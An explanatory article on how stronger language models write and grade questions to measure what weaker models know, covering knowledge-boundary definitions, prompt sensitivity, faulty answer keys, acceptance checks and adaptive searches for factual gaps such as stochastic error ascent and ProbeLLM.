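# Using a stronger language model to find out what a weaker one knows, and where the method fails

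## What counts as knowing, and how one model examines another

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict how text continues. In the process it picks up facts about history, medicine, football and much else, but nobody, including its developers, has a list of them. The usual way to find out what a model knows is to ask it questions and count the right answers. People used to write those questions by hand, but increasingly another language model, usually a larger one, writes them and often grades the answers too.

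In one such examination, Gemini-2.5-Pro, a large Google model, reads the opening of the Wikipedia article on Love and Money, a band from Glasgow. It picks out one fact, that three former members of Friends Again founded the band with the bassist Bobby Paterson, and writes a question asking for the bassist's name. Gemma3-1B, a far smaller Google model, answers the question eight times without access to the article. Gemini-2.5-Pro compares each reply with the name in the article and marks it correct, incorrect, partly correct or impossible to judge. The grade is the number of correct replies divided by the total of correct and incorrect ones, so five correct replies, two incorrect ones and one refusal give 5/7, or about 0.71. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models this way on 2,150 facts, with ten questions for each fact.

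The examination has four roles. A question writer composes the probes, which are questions that test for a particular fact or skill. An answer key holds the answers that count as correct, a grader decides whether a reply is right, and the examinee is the model whose knowledge the test is meant to measure. The model that writes the questions is called the examiner, whatever other roles it fills. In the study by Calderon and colleagues, Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote the questions, graded the replies and was one of the 13 examinees, while Wikipedia supplied the key. In the Language-Model-as-an-Examiner study, the examiner graded from its own knowledge, with no written key. In *Ask-E*, Pratt, Park and colleagues (2026) don't use the question writer to produce the key. A separate model solves each question three times, and the question counts only if the three solutions agree.

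One reason to use a model as the examiner is cost. Hand-made tests take more expertise to write as models improve, and Pratt and colleagues note that models also reach top scores on them sooner. By contrast, the full Wikipedia examination costs about $500 for a leading model. Wang and Lu (2026) point out in *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models* that a model can also write new questions on demand and follow up on a reply, which a fixed test cannot do. The examiner is normally the stronger model because it often has to produce the right answer as well as the question. However, researchers may only assume that it knows more, as Wang and Lu did when they used GLM-4-9B to question smaller models.

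### The knowledge boundary

A model's knowledge boundary separates the questions it can answer correctly from those it cannot, under a stated rule for asking and grading. Researchers have chosen quite different rules.

Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models*, start from the observation that a single fact has a nearly endless number of wordings. Take one fact, and let Q be the set of all pairs of a question q and a right answer a that express it. P(a | q) is the probability that the model produces a in reply to q. Yin and colleagues set a threshold ε, higher than 0.5 and at most 1, and sort facts into three classes:

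- Prompt-agnostic knowledge: P(a | q) > ε for every pair in Q. The model answers correctly under every wording. (A prompt is the text that a user gives the model.)
- Prompt-sensitive knowledge: P(a | q) > ε for some pairs in Q but not for all.
- Unanswerable knowledge: P(a | q) < ε for every pair in Q.

The first two classes lie inside the boundary, so a fact needs only one working wording to fall inside it. The choice of threshold matters, because at ε = 0.95 a fact that the model gets right nine times in ten under every wording counts as unanswerable.

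Nobody can try every wording, so Yin and colleagues wrote an algorithm that adjusts a prompt step by step to make the right answer more probable, with a penalty for drifting from the original meaning. On one set of facts, LLaMA2, a 2023 model with seven billion parameters (learned numbers), answered 24% correctly with one randomly chosen wording, 50% when a correct answer to any of the listed paraphrases counted, and 70% with the optimised prompt.

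A search like this can produce prompts that steer the model towards the answer. Yin and colleagues checked for this by running the search on false statements, where success would suggest steering. With their method, LLaMA2 produced the false answer in 3.4% of cases, compared with 88% for an older search method that ignored meaning. But human judges found that only 80% to 86% of the optimised prompts kept the original meaning, and one of the published successes contains a hint. The original prompt said that the plant *Isatis tinctoria* is a source of something, for the model to complete. The optimised version called it a source of "the natural dye", which makes indigo much easier to guess.

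A later survey, *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), separates what a model stores from what a tester has observed. A fact lies inside the parametric boundary if the model stores it in its parameters, so that at least one possible wording of the question would elicit it. It lies inside the outward boundary if the model answers correctly under every wording in the limited set tested. The third and widest boundary, the universal one, encloses everything that people know and can put into questions. Testing more wordings can reveal more facts inside the parametric boundary, but it can also remove facts from the outward one and never adds any to it.

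Calderon and colleagues use the fact that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club to illustrate a familiar weakness of language models. A model may name the club when the question gives the band, yet fail to name the band when the question gives the club. If both questions count as wordings of one fact, then the fact is prompt-sensitive in Yin and colleagues' scheme and inside the model's boundary. In the survey's terms, it is inside the parametric boundary, but it is outside the outward boundary if the tester asked both questions and inside it if the tester asked only for the club.

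Researchers disagree about whether both questions express one fact. Yin and colleagues do not let a rewording change the subject of the original question. The reversed question does change it, so on a strict reading the model knows one fact and lacks another. Calderon and colleagues treat both directions as one fact, which a model knows only if it scores above 0.5 on each of four questions, two in each direction. Their rule requires success under every wording tested, while Yin and colleagues require success under any one, so the same model will appear to know much less under Calderon and colleagues' rule.

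Wang and Lu use the same term in yet another sense. They place a question inside the boundary if the model's reply has low entropy and outside if it has high entropy, where entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible words. This measures confidence, which is only loosely related to being right. Their "inside" questions include which treaty ended the Russo-Persian War, although Russia and Persia fought several wars. Their "outside" questions include whether human creativity has limits, which has no agreed answer for a model to know.

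### How much the wording matters

Prompt sensitivity is the tendency of a model's answers to change when the wording of a question changes but its meaning does not. Yin and colleagues measured a very large gap in small models released between 2019 and 2023, but part of that gap arises because a model given several paraphrases gets several attempts.

Much of the remaining variation comes from how replies are graded. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the same questions under 12 prompt templates. When a rigid formula scored the replies, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 depending on the template. The standard deviation across templates fell from 0.28 to 0.005 when another model graded the replies by meaning.

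Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artifact of evaluation. Their human check supports this better for plain facts than for hard problems. Annotators reached the same verdict under all 12 prompt templates for 88% of 50 questions from SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, but for only 52% of 50 questions from GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science.

The Wikipedia examination gives similar evidence for facts. Calderon and colleagues compared questions close to Wikipedia's wording with conversational versions in 104 statistical tests and found no significant difference. These tests compare overall success rates, so they could miss changes on individual facts that cancel out. Reversing the question did lower the success rate. Among facts that GPT-5 could complete in their original passage, it answered 82.9% in the direct form and 74% in the reversed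 form when it had to reply without reasoning first. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that answers to subjective questions were less stable than answers to objective ones, though the size of the effect depended on the model, the dataset and the kind of rewording. A few plain rewordings are probably enough to test for facts, provided that the grader reads for meaning and some of the questions are reversed.

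### What a wrong answer can mean

A model that does not know a fact usually either guesses or declines to answer, and models differ greatly in how often they do each. On *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test built on a database of linked facts, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave acceptable answers in 38.80% of cases. Llama made something up in 30.00% of cases and declined in the remaining 31%, while Gemma made something up in 58.67% and hardly ever declined.

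Declining to answer can also hide what a model knows. The least forthcoming model in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual reliability, attempted only 42% of the questions, so it could not have scored above 42% whatever it knew. *Jais 3* (2026), which presents Arabic-centred models, therefore measures what a model knows separately from what it does when it does not know. A model will still refuse some questions it could have answered. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) explains that nobody can count these refusals directly, because doing so requires an independent record of what the model knows, which is what the examiner is trying to establish.

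Failures of reasoning are harder to spot because they look like any other wrong answer. For *KLEAR*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) collected 5,808 wrong answers from three Korean models and had GPT-5.4 read the models' written reasoning to identify the cause of each error. On questions that needed only recall, 69.8% of the errors came mainly from missing or mistaken knowledge, and 21.1% from misapplying knowledge the model had recalled correctly. The remaining 9% or so were unusable outputs or faulty questions. On questions that required applying a rule to a case, the two causes were about equally common. The exact shares are somewhat uncertain because they depend on how GPT-5.4 interpreted the other models' reasoning.

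Reasoning also affects recall itself. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found that letting a model reason before it answers brings out facts that it otherwise almost never produces, even for simple questions with no steps to work through. A miss by a model that had to answer at once is therefore weak evidence that the fact is absent, and any rule for asking should state whether the model could reason first. (How to estimate what a model stores but does not express is a problem of its own.)

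A model can also get a question wrong by misreading it. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *LLMEval-Fair*, sorted models' failures on Chinese university exam questions by hand, and they list misunderstanding the question separately from gaps in subject knowledge, factual errors, faulty logic and formatting failures. For example, a model that misses the word "first" in a question about a band's first bassist may name a later one even though it knows both.

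A wrong answer can mean that the model lacks a fact, failed to retrieve it, made a reasoning error or misread the question, or that the test itself is faulty. A single reply is seldom enough to tell which, but follow-up questions help identify the cause. If the model answers correctly when the question is reworded, it had the fact. If it still fails after the examiner supplies the fact, something other than a missing fact is at least partly to blame. Kim and colleagues saw such failures on their harder questions. Short questions about single facts are the safest way to measure knowledge alone.

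### Accuracy, rank correlation and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly, but it depends on whether refusals are counted. A model with 60 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 20 refusals has an accuracy of 60% on all questions and 75% on those it attempted. Accuracy on all questions rewards guessing, because a guess may be right and a refusal never is. *AA-Omniscience* corrects for this by subtracting wrong answers from right ones and dividing by the total number of questions, which gives this model a score of 40 out of 100. If the model guessed on the 20 questions it refused and got five right, its accuracy on all questions would rise to 65% and its score would fall to 30.

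Rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree. It runs from 1 for identical orderings to −1 for exactly reversed ones. The common version, Spearman's, is ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (K(K² − 1)), where K is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. If two tests rank four models and disagree only about which of the top two comes first, two models have d = 1 and the others have d = 0, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Hua and colleagues used this measure to compare prompt templates. For four openly available models on ARC-Challenge, the average correlation between the rankings was 0.30 with rigid scoring and 0.92 when a model graded the answers.

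AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) can measure how well someone predicts which questions a model will get right. It is the chance that a randomly chosen question the model answered correctly received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen one it missed, with ties counting half. If the predictions were 0.9 and 0.6 for two questions the model got right, and 0.7 and 0.2 for two it got wrong, three of the four possible pairs would be in the right order (only 0.6 against 0.7 would not), so the AUROC would be 0.75. Random predictions give 0.5 on average, and perfect ordering gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions, so halving all four would leave it at 0.75, even though the predicted chances of success would be very different.

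## Writing questions and securing correct answers

An examiner can write questions from its own memory or from a supplied document. When it relies on memory, it can ask about anything it has learned, but the answer key is only as accurate as that memory. It can take the answers from a document instead, but then it can ask only about what the document contains.

### Questions from memory

In *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Language-Model-as-an-Examiner*, Bai, Ying and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, write a test from memory. They drew 1,000 domains at random from Google Trends' search categories, such as cosmetic surgery and health policy, and asked for ten questions on each, three with answers of up to 20 words and seven with answers of up to 100. The prompt also told GPT-4 to make sure it could "confidently answer" every question. GPT-4 graded the resulting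 10,000-question test against its own answers.

GPT-4 also wrote follow-up questions, but only after answers it had judged correct. For example, after Flan-T5, a Google model, correctly named silicon as the main material in semiconductor devices, GPT-4 asked what advantages silicon has. Flan-T5 replied that it is nonrenewable and the most abundant element on Earth, which GPT-4 marked wrong. LLaMA-65B, an early Meta model, earned full marks on 62.9% of first questions and 53.2% of follow-ups, even though it had just earned full marks on the same topics. These follow-ups measure how far a model's knowledge extends beyond a correct answer, but they cannot explain why it got a first question wrong.

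Bai and colleagues let the examiner write the questions because it had graded answers to other people's questions poorly. In a pilot study, GPT-4 graded a smaller LLaMA model's answers to 100 items from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and 18 of its judgements were wrong. One query asked for the name of the first earthquake early warning system. GPT-4 accepted LLaMA's answer, ShakeAlert, although the answer key gave the Mexican Seismic Alert System. GPT-4 also rejected 1966 as the year two-dollar bills stopped being produced, while the human judge accepted it. The dataset's key lists the bill as a current denomination, which fits GPT-4's verdict better than the human one, so at least one of the 18 errors was partly due to a badly framed question.

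GPT-4 did far better on its own questions. Human experts checked its answers to a random sample of 100 and found them all correct. This is partly because GPT-4 chose what to ask within each domain and was told to ask only what it could answer, so questions it would have got wrong were unlikely to enter the test.

The selection also changed the kind of question. Only 22% of GPT-4's questions asked for a particular fact, compared with 78% of Natural Questions. Many of the others were like one about the short- and long-term effects of divorce on children, which has a wide range of acceptable answers. A random sample of 100 would contain only about 22 tests of factual recall. Even for questions of the same kind, 100 correct answers out of 100 are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%. The result is good evidence that GPT-4 correctly answers questions it chose itself, but it does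 not show that GPT-4 could reliably grade answers to questions chosen by others.

Selecting questions this way also narrows coverage, because a test that avoids the examiner's gaps cannot measure what the examinee knows there. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) give some idea of how a model's memory thins out. They had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory, starting with one on the engineer Vannevar Bush and following the links in each new article. In a random sample of articles on subjects that Wikipedia covers, Wikipedia confirmed 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2% and did not settle the other 30.5%. The confirmed share fell from 94% one link from the start to 56% six links away, while the contradicted share never exceeded 2%.

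Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model remains accurate on obscure subjects but the reference sources don't cover them. They may be right, but sources are also unlikely to contradict an invented detail about an obscure subject. Either way, an answer key written from the examiner's memory is dependable for well-known subjects but hard to check for obscure ones. The choice of examiner also largely determines what the test covers. When three models started from the same article and wrote about 120,000 articles each, only 7.3% of the subjects appeared in all three collections.

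### Questions from a document

Song, Ding and colleagues (2025) used Wikipedia as the source for their questions in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*. Their method, stochastic error ascent, picks paragraphs from a collection of 28.8 million, favouring topics similar to those on which the examinee has already failed. OpenAI's GPT-4o received an article's title and one paragraph, and wrote four-option multiple-choice questions with the answers marked. The prompt told it that the examinee would not see the paragraph, so each question had to supply enough background and could not refer to the text. GPT-4o then rephrased the questions so that an examinee would not fail merely because of unlucky wording. Generating 20,000 questions cost about $30.

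Five college-level students checked 1,000 of these questions against the source paragraphs, and every question passed. This is strong evidence that GPT-4o copies answers from a paragraph accurately. However, the students had only the same paragraphs as GPT-4o, so they could not tell whether a paragraph was wrong or out of date. The check also did not cover whether someone without the paragraph would understand the question, or whether a second answer would be equally correct. In *MisleadQA* (2026), a test of how models handle misleading context, two annotators approved 149 of 150 sampled items, but they also took the source facts as given.

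When researchers build a test set from an existing one, they can carry over its errors. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traced mistakes in two popular test sets, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, into later sets derived from them, sometimes across many generated variants.

Relying on documents also limits coverage. Wikipedia had an article on only 567 of 1,000 randomly chosen subjects from GPT-5-mini's encyclopedia, so a Wikipedia-based test would miss the rest. But with a document, the examiner can ask about facts it doesn't know, which it can't do from memory. A sensible compromise is for the examiner to propose topics from memory and then find a document that gives the correct answer to each question.

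### A faulty question and its repair

Song and colleagues published five questions that GPT-4o had failed, and one of them is faulty even though its key is true. GPT-4o wrote the faulty question from the Wikipedia article on the Ghanaian artist Paa Joe. It asks which venue hosted the "Six Feet Under" exhibition "during the years 2007 and 2008", and the key is the Deutsches Hygiene-Museum in Dresden. Without the article, GPT-4o named the Kunstmuseum Bern, which Song and colleagues counted as misinformation.

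The exhibition began in Bern, where it ran from 2 November 2006 to 21 January 2007, and was shown in Dresden from 22 September 2007 to 30 March 2008, according to the Felix Gonzalez-Torres Foundation's *Six Feet Under* page. The Bern announcement, e-flux's *SIX FEET UNDER* (2006), lists Paa Joe among the artists, so this is the exhibition in the question.

Both museums therefore hosted the exhibition in 2007. Dresden is the better answer because only Dresden hosted it in both years, but a reader could easily take the two years as approximate dates for a touring show. Although GPT-4o's reply wrongly dated the Bern show to 2008 as well, it included a real venue of the right exhibition, so it is poor evidence that the model knew nothing about the exhibition.

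The repaired question would be "Which museum hosted the exhibition 'Six Feet Under: Autopsy of Our Relation to the Dead' from September 2007 to March 2008?" The full title rules out other uses of the common phrase "six feet under", and the months leave Dresden as the only correct answer. The original key was correct, so comparing it with the source paragraph would not have revealed the problem.

### Acceptance checks

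A question should pass five checks before it goes to the examinee. The first three often lead to rewording, so they come before the two that test the final wording.

The examiner, or preferably another model, first reads the question without its source document. The automated system that wrote the 6,000 questions of *AA-Omniscience* included a similar step. One draft asked which error "the example of super.prop" produces, which makes sense only to someone looking at the same page. The revised version asks which type of JavaScript error results from using the delete operator on super.prop. The system discarded a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because no rewording would make it a question about Python.

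The question must also have exactly one correct answer, or a key that lists every acceptable one. One question in *AA-Omniscience* was about which case dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law. Many cases have, so the system narrowed the question to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. For the Korean test *KLEAR*, a model solved each multiple-choice item without relying on the proposed key, then labelled every option as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. An item failed if more than one option was correct or any option was ambiguous.

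Models asked to write wrong options often write correct ones by mistake. Models wrote the additional wrong options in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the widely used exam question set MMLU. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the share of questions with a supposedly wrong option that is actually correct rose from 10% in MMLU to 22% in MMLU-Pro. One question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The keyed answer is "zero", but a model added the option "does not change", which is also correct.

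Checking only for wrong keys would miss most faults of this kind. For *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, audited medical exam questions, including 445 on which four leading models disagreed. A second reviewer, told to defend the published key, upheld the auditor's objection to 60 of them. Of these 60 questions, 39 were ambiguous or otherwise flawed, 15 had another equally defensible answer, two had an outdated key, and only four had a key that was simply wrong. Both reviews relied on models, so clinicians may revise these numbers, but the pattern fits the exhibition question well.

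A question about a fact that can change needs a date or version number, such as the year when asking who leads a company or the release when asking about software. It also helps to record when the answer first became public, as *AA-Omniscience* does. If the answer became public after the examinee's training data ended, a wrong response does not show that the examinee failed to learn something available to it.

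The next check is whether the answer stays the same when the question is reworded. A model is given the document and answers several versions of the question. If its answers differ, a rewording has probably changed the meaning. The model needs the document because, without it, ordinary prompt sensitivity could change the answers and make sound versions look faulty.

Rewording a question can also introduce flaws. Balepur and colleagues asked three models to fix writing flaws in questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The share of questions with two or more flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but the models introduced a new flaw into 56% to 68% of the questions. Every rewritten question should go through the earlier checks again.

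Finally, an independent solver answers the question several times without seeing the answer key. For a document-based question, the solver should have the document, or the check will reject questions that are merely difficult. For a memory-based question, the solver should at least be a different model from the writer, because a model can repeat its own mistake on every attempt.

Two small audits suggest that automatic screening finds bad answer keys. In *MOSAIC* (2026), a test of long-term memory in conversational systems, annotators judged the key correct in all 30 sampled questions that had passed an automatic check, but on average in only 55.7% of judgements on 70 questions that had failed it. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026), an author looked up the answers to 100 questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions written by people. Three keys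 were wrong, and the model had missed all three questions, as expected, because a model rarely matches a wrong key by chance.

Models' disagreement with the answer key is a reason to review it, but doesn't prove it wrong. On 94 questions in the medical audit, at least eight of twelve models chose the same answer, and it differed from the key. The reviewers found fault with the question or its key in 59 of these cases. They upheld the key in the other 35, so most of the models had apparently made the same mistake.

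### Error rates in recent audits

Error rates in audits from 2025 and 2026 range from zero to more than one in ten, largely because the auditors checked different things. *X-Coder* (2026) is a collection of synthetic programming tasks for training models. *HiEviDR-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can combine evidence into conclusions, and *RARE* (2026) tests document search. People did the checking in each case below.

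| Source | What people checked | Share with faults |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | 1,000 answers against their source paragraphs | 0% |
| *HiEviDR-Bench* | Questions and answers that had passed strict filters | 1.5% of questions, 0.7% of answers |
| *RARE* | 120 items that a model's question filter had passed | 10% |
| *X-Coder* | 150 tasks and their reference solutions | 10% poorly defined, 12.7% with a wrong solution |

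Questions written by people are not necessarily better. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found problems with up to 30% of the examples in three established reading-comprehension sets. The problems arose mostly because the questions were too open-ended for anyone to list every acceptable answer.

Faulty questions tend to make an examinee look less knowledgeable than it is. Balepur and colleagues tested ten models on 12 multiple-choice sets and found that they averaged 75% accuracy on questions with at least two writing flaws and 83% on the others. Poor writing may not explain the whole gap, since the flawed questions could also be harder. The flaw counts are also rough. The best single model judge agreed with human annotators on 82% of labels, compared with the 74% agreement that would result from labeling every question flawless.

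Some faults are easy to filter out once someone has inspected them. In *X-Coder*, 94% of the wrong test outputs came from tasks that did not specify their input and output format, and a simple program could detect such tasks. Ambiguity is harder to filter out, and strict filters discard a lot. Only 3,407 of 30,000 starting points for *HiEviDR-Bench* led to a question that passed every filter. In *RARE*, the question filter caught 84% of the faulty items in the sample, but 59 of the 120 items it rejected were sound.

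Losing sound questions does little harm if the losses are random, but a model's rejections may not be. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) found that when a language model screened tests built from pairs of nearly identical sentences, the tests became easier for language models. If the same happens with factual questions, a filtered test will overstate what the examinee knows. An examiner's operators can check for this by having people review a sample of the rejected questions and restore the sound ones, as *MOSAIC* did with 44 questions that had failed its automatic check.

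## Searching for what the model does not know

An examiner that can write sound questions still has to choose topics. The Wikipedia collection that Song and colleagues searched has 7.1 million articles, far too many to test them all. A random sample is the right way to estimate how much a model knows overall, but a poor way to find particular gaps, because a good model has few of them and they tend to cluster.

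Suppose a model does badly on 2% of the paragraphs in an encyclopedia, and the examiner can test only 1,000. A random sample would include about 20 weak paragraphs. Suppose also that half of the paragraphs most similar to a weak one are weak too. The examiner could test 200 paragraphs at random, find about four weak ones, and use the remaining 800 tests on paragraphs similar to those four. If the clusters of weak paragraphs are large enough, this would find about 400 more. However, the resulting failure rate of 40% could not be used as an estimate for the whole encyclopedia.

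Two recent studies of other kinds of failure found a similar advantage. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) compared ways of choosing test scenarios for AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. With 50 tests, the adaptive methods did 66% to 86% as well as a tester who knew every result in advance, while random and uniform selection did about 24% as well. In *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026), which tested assistants that answer questions about meetings, a search guided by earlier results found 2.5 times as many failures per question as random probing.

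### Following errors through an encyclopedia

Stochastic error ascent, the method of Song and colleagues, assumes that a model which fails on one paragraph will probably fail on similar ones. It works as follows:

1. Draw 40 paragraphs at random from Wikipedia's 13 top-level categories.
2. Have GPT-4o write 25 four-option questions on each paragraph, and put them to the examinee. The paragraph's error rate is the share of wrong answers.
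3. Mark every paragraph with an error rate above 0.5 as a source, and remove it from the pool so that later rounds cannot retrieve it again.
4. Retrieve up to 50 paragraphs similar to each source, and draw the next batch of 40 from them at random.
5. Average the error rates of each source's descendants, the paragraphs to which it has led. Drop the source if the average is below 0.5.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

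The retrieval in step 4 uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers (a vector) so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The similarity of two texts with vectors a and b is a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖), which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. To save time, the method first compares the sources with the opening summaries of articles, and then with paragraphs in the closest articles.

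The threshold of 0.5 is stricter than it looks. A model that guesses at random whenever it lacks a fact still gets a quarter of those questions right, so an error rate of 0.5 means it knew only about a third of the answers.

The table shows two rounds on a small invented encyclopedia, with four paragraphs per round, ten questions per paragraph and a budget of 80 questions.

| Round | Paragraph | How it was chosen | Wrong answers out of 10 |
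|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The 1984 football season | At random | 7 |
| 1 | A painter's exhibitions | At random | 6 |
| 1 | Rivers of the north | At random | 1 |
| 1 | Bread | At random | 0 |
| 2 | The 1985 football season | Similar to the 1984 season | 8 |
| 2 | The 1986 football season | Similar to the 1984 season | 6 |
| 2 | The painter's childhood | Similar to the exhibitions | 2 |
| 2 | The painter's museum | Similar to the exhibitions | 3 |

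After round 1, the 1984 season and the exhibitions become sources. In round 2, the examinee's error rate rises from 35% to 47.5%. The method keeps the 1984 season as a source because the error rate on its descendants averages 70%, and drops the exhibitions because the rate on theirs averages only 25%. The budget runs out here, but with a larger one, a third round would search near the three football seasons.

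Suppose the examinee also knows nothing about the country's medieval coins. The search may never reach that topic, because it spreads only from topics where round 1 found errors, and no paragraph in round 1 covered anything similar.

The example counts every retrieved paragraph as a descendant, but Song and colleagues' written definition counts only those that also exceeded the error threshold. Under that definition, with both thresholds at 0.5, the descendants' average error could never fall below 0.5, so no source with descendants would drop out.

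### What the search found and what it cost

Song and colleagues ran the search on eight models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B. Each search lasted 20 rounds and used 20,000 questions. The overall error rate rose steeply in the early rounds and then levelled off.

Song and colleagues repeated the search with parts removed, on four models, to see which steps mattered. When random batches replaced the batches of similar paragraphs, the overall error rate barely rose. Without pruning, the search matched the full version for a few rounds and then fell behind. These results are good evidence that the models' errors cluster by subject, though the clusters are loose. The researchers trained BERT, a small older language model, to predict from a paragraph's text whether GPT-4o would get most of the questions on it wrong, and it was right about 68% of the time.

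Writing the questions cost a similar amount for every examinee, but answering them cost anywhere from $0.35 for GPT-4o-mini to $48.36 for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 reasons at length before answering and produced 19.6 million tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with about 125,000 for GPT-4o-mini.

When Song and colleagues started an error-maximising search from paragraphs drawn without regard to category, the errors clustered around baseball, college football polls, railway projects and Russian localities. Wikipedia has thousands of near-identical paragraphs on such subjects, full of dates and scores that few people need a model to remember. Finding gaps that matter therefore requires restricting the pool of paragraphs before the search begins.

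### Searching by topic

An earlier method, *AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024), builds in such a restriction. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 propose five topics at a time, such as the timeline of the Second World War, and kept only those whose Wikipedia article had at least 500,000 views. GPT-4 wrote 50 questions on each topic from the relevant articles, and an examinee answered them without seeing the articles. The researchers then gave GPT-4 a list of all earlier topics with the examinee's accuracy on each and asked it for harder ones. After eight rounds, they chose the topic that best combined difficulty, a wide spread of scores between models and an unexpected ranking of those models. A run cost about $15.

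Showing GPT-4 the earlier accuracies helped it find much harder topics. In history, the best model's error rate was 10% on existing exams, 26% on topics GPT-4 proposed without seeing earlier results, and 44% on topics from the full search. In science, the rates were 40%, 14% and 48%, so the topics GPT-4 proposed as hard without seeing earlier results were much easier than existing exams.

One of the gaps it found was Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford. Google's Gemini Pro ranked sixth on average on existing economics tests but 16th on this topic. The sample questions give some reason for caution about this result. For a question about the major advantage Fordism brought to industrial production, the expected answer is that it cut the manpower a factory needed. A model that answered "lower costs" would know something about Fordism but could still be marked wrong.

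Song and colleagues had AutoBencher write 2,000 questions across the 13 Wikipedia categories and compared them with 2,000 questions from their own search. The eight models' average error rate was 0.30 on AutoBencher's questions and 0.38 on the search's, which is 26.7% higher. The gap was widest for DeepSeek-V3, at 0.26 against 0.42. If the comparison kept AutoBencher's filter for popular topics, part of the difference is due to the search's questions being more obscure.

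### Searching by task

*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) describes a method for mapping a model's abilities as well as its failures. The examiner keeps an archive of earlier tasks and is shown a random selection of them each time it proposes a new one. It writes the new task as a short program with instructions and a scoring rule, and discards it if it is too similar to the closest tasks in the archive. The examinee attempts each remaining task several times. The method records consistent success as a capability and consistent failure as a failure mode.

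With GPT-4o as both examiner and examinee, 5,000 proposals yielded 1,330 new tasks at about $0.10 each, and human reviewers judged 92.2% of the tasks valid. About a fifth of the proposals were still new at the end, so the search was far from exhausting the possible tasks. With Claude Sonnet 3.5 as examiner, the same number of proposals yielded 2,873 new tasks, many of them more abstract.

Most of these tasks test skills rather than knowledge. For example, GPT-4o had to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise each word and replace "dog" with "cat". It did the first two but did not replace "dog".

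Song and colleagues report that stochastic error ascent found 40.7 times as many errors as Automated Capability Discovery on the same budget, at 1/599 of the cost per error. But they counted failed tasks for Automated Capability Discovery and error-prone paragraphs for their own method. A failed task might be a logic puzzle that the examinee can never solve, while an error-prone paragraph is one on which it missed more than half of the questions. Automated Capability Discovery also discards tasks that resemble earlier ones, whereas stochastic error ascent looks for paragraphs that resemble earlier ones. These ratios show that following errors through an encyclopedia is a cheap way to collect factual weak spots, but they do not measure how much more ignorance the method uncovers. The comparison with AutoBencher is much more informative because it counts wrong answers for both methods.

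### Balancing new topics against known weak spots

*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a successor, addresses the problem of the medieval coins, where a search stays close to the first errors it finds. It arranges the questions in a tree, with each new question based on an earlier one. The examiner can either vary an earlier question slightly, to explore a weak spot, or write one on a topic unlike those covered so far. It can search the web and run code to establish the correct answer.

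To decide where to grow the tree, the method gives each branch a score:

score = (failures / n) + β√(ln N / n)

Here n is the number of questions from the branch, N is the number from its parent, and β sets how strongly the search favours branches with few questions. Suppose a football branch has produced six failures in ten questions and a coins branch has produced one failure in two, with β = 0.5. Football scores 0.6 + 0.25 = 0.85 and coins score 0.5 + 0.56 = 1.06, so the next question is about coins, even though football has the higher failure rate. As the coins branch grows, its bonus (the second term in the sum) shrinks, and the search returns to football unless coins keep producing failures.

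Huang and colleagues tested 12 models with 100 questions generated from each of five existing test sets. On the questions generated from MMLU, error rates ranged from 36% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 86% for Llama-3.1-8B. With the same examiner, two older search methods produced error rates of 67% and 46% on Llama-3.1-8B. Each question cost less than $0.10. Across OpenAI's models, the average error rate fell from 75% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023, to 29% for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. The number of distinct clusters of failures fell from 16 to 5, and one of the remaining clusters concerned a fine point of electron spectroscopy. Huang and colleagues didn't test stochastic error ascent, so nobody knows which method finds more factual gaps for the same money. The five test sets also include programming and common-sense problems, so many of the errors are not gaps in knowledge.

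### Faulty questions look like gaps

Questions with wrong answer keys do more harm in a search for errors than in an ordinary test. Human reviewers found wrong keys in 5% of AutoBencher's questions and judged about 94% of ProbeLLM's keys correct. Suppose 5% of keys are wrong and the examinee can answer 90% of the sound questions. Out of 1,000 questions, it will miss 95 sound ones and nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, so about a third of its apparent gaps in knowledge are faults in the test. An adaptive search makes this worse because it writes more questions like the ones the examinee missed.

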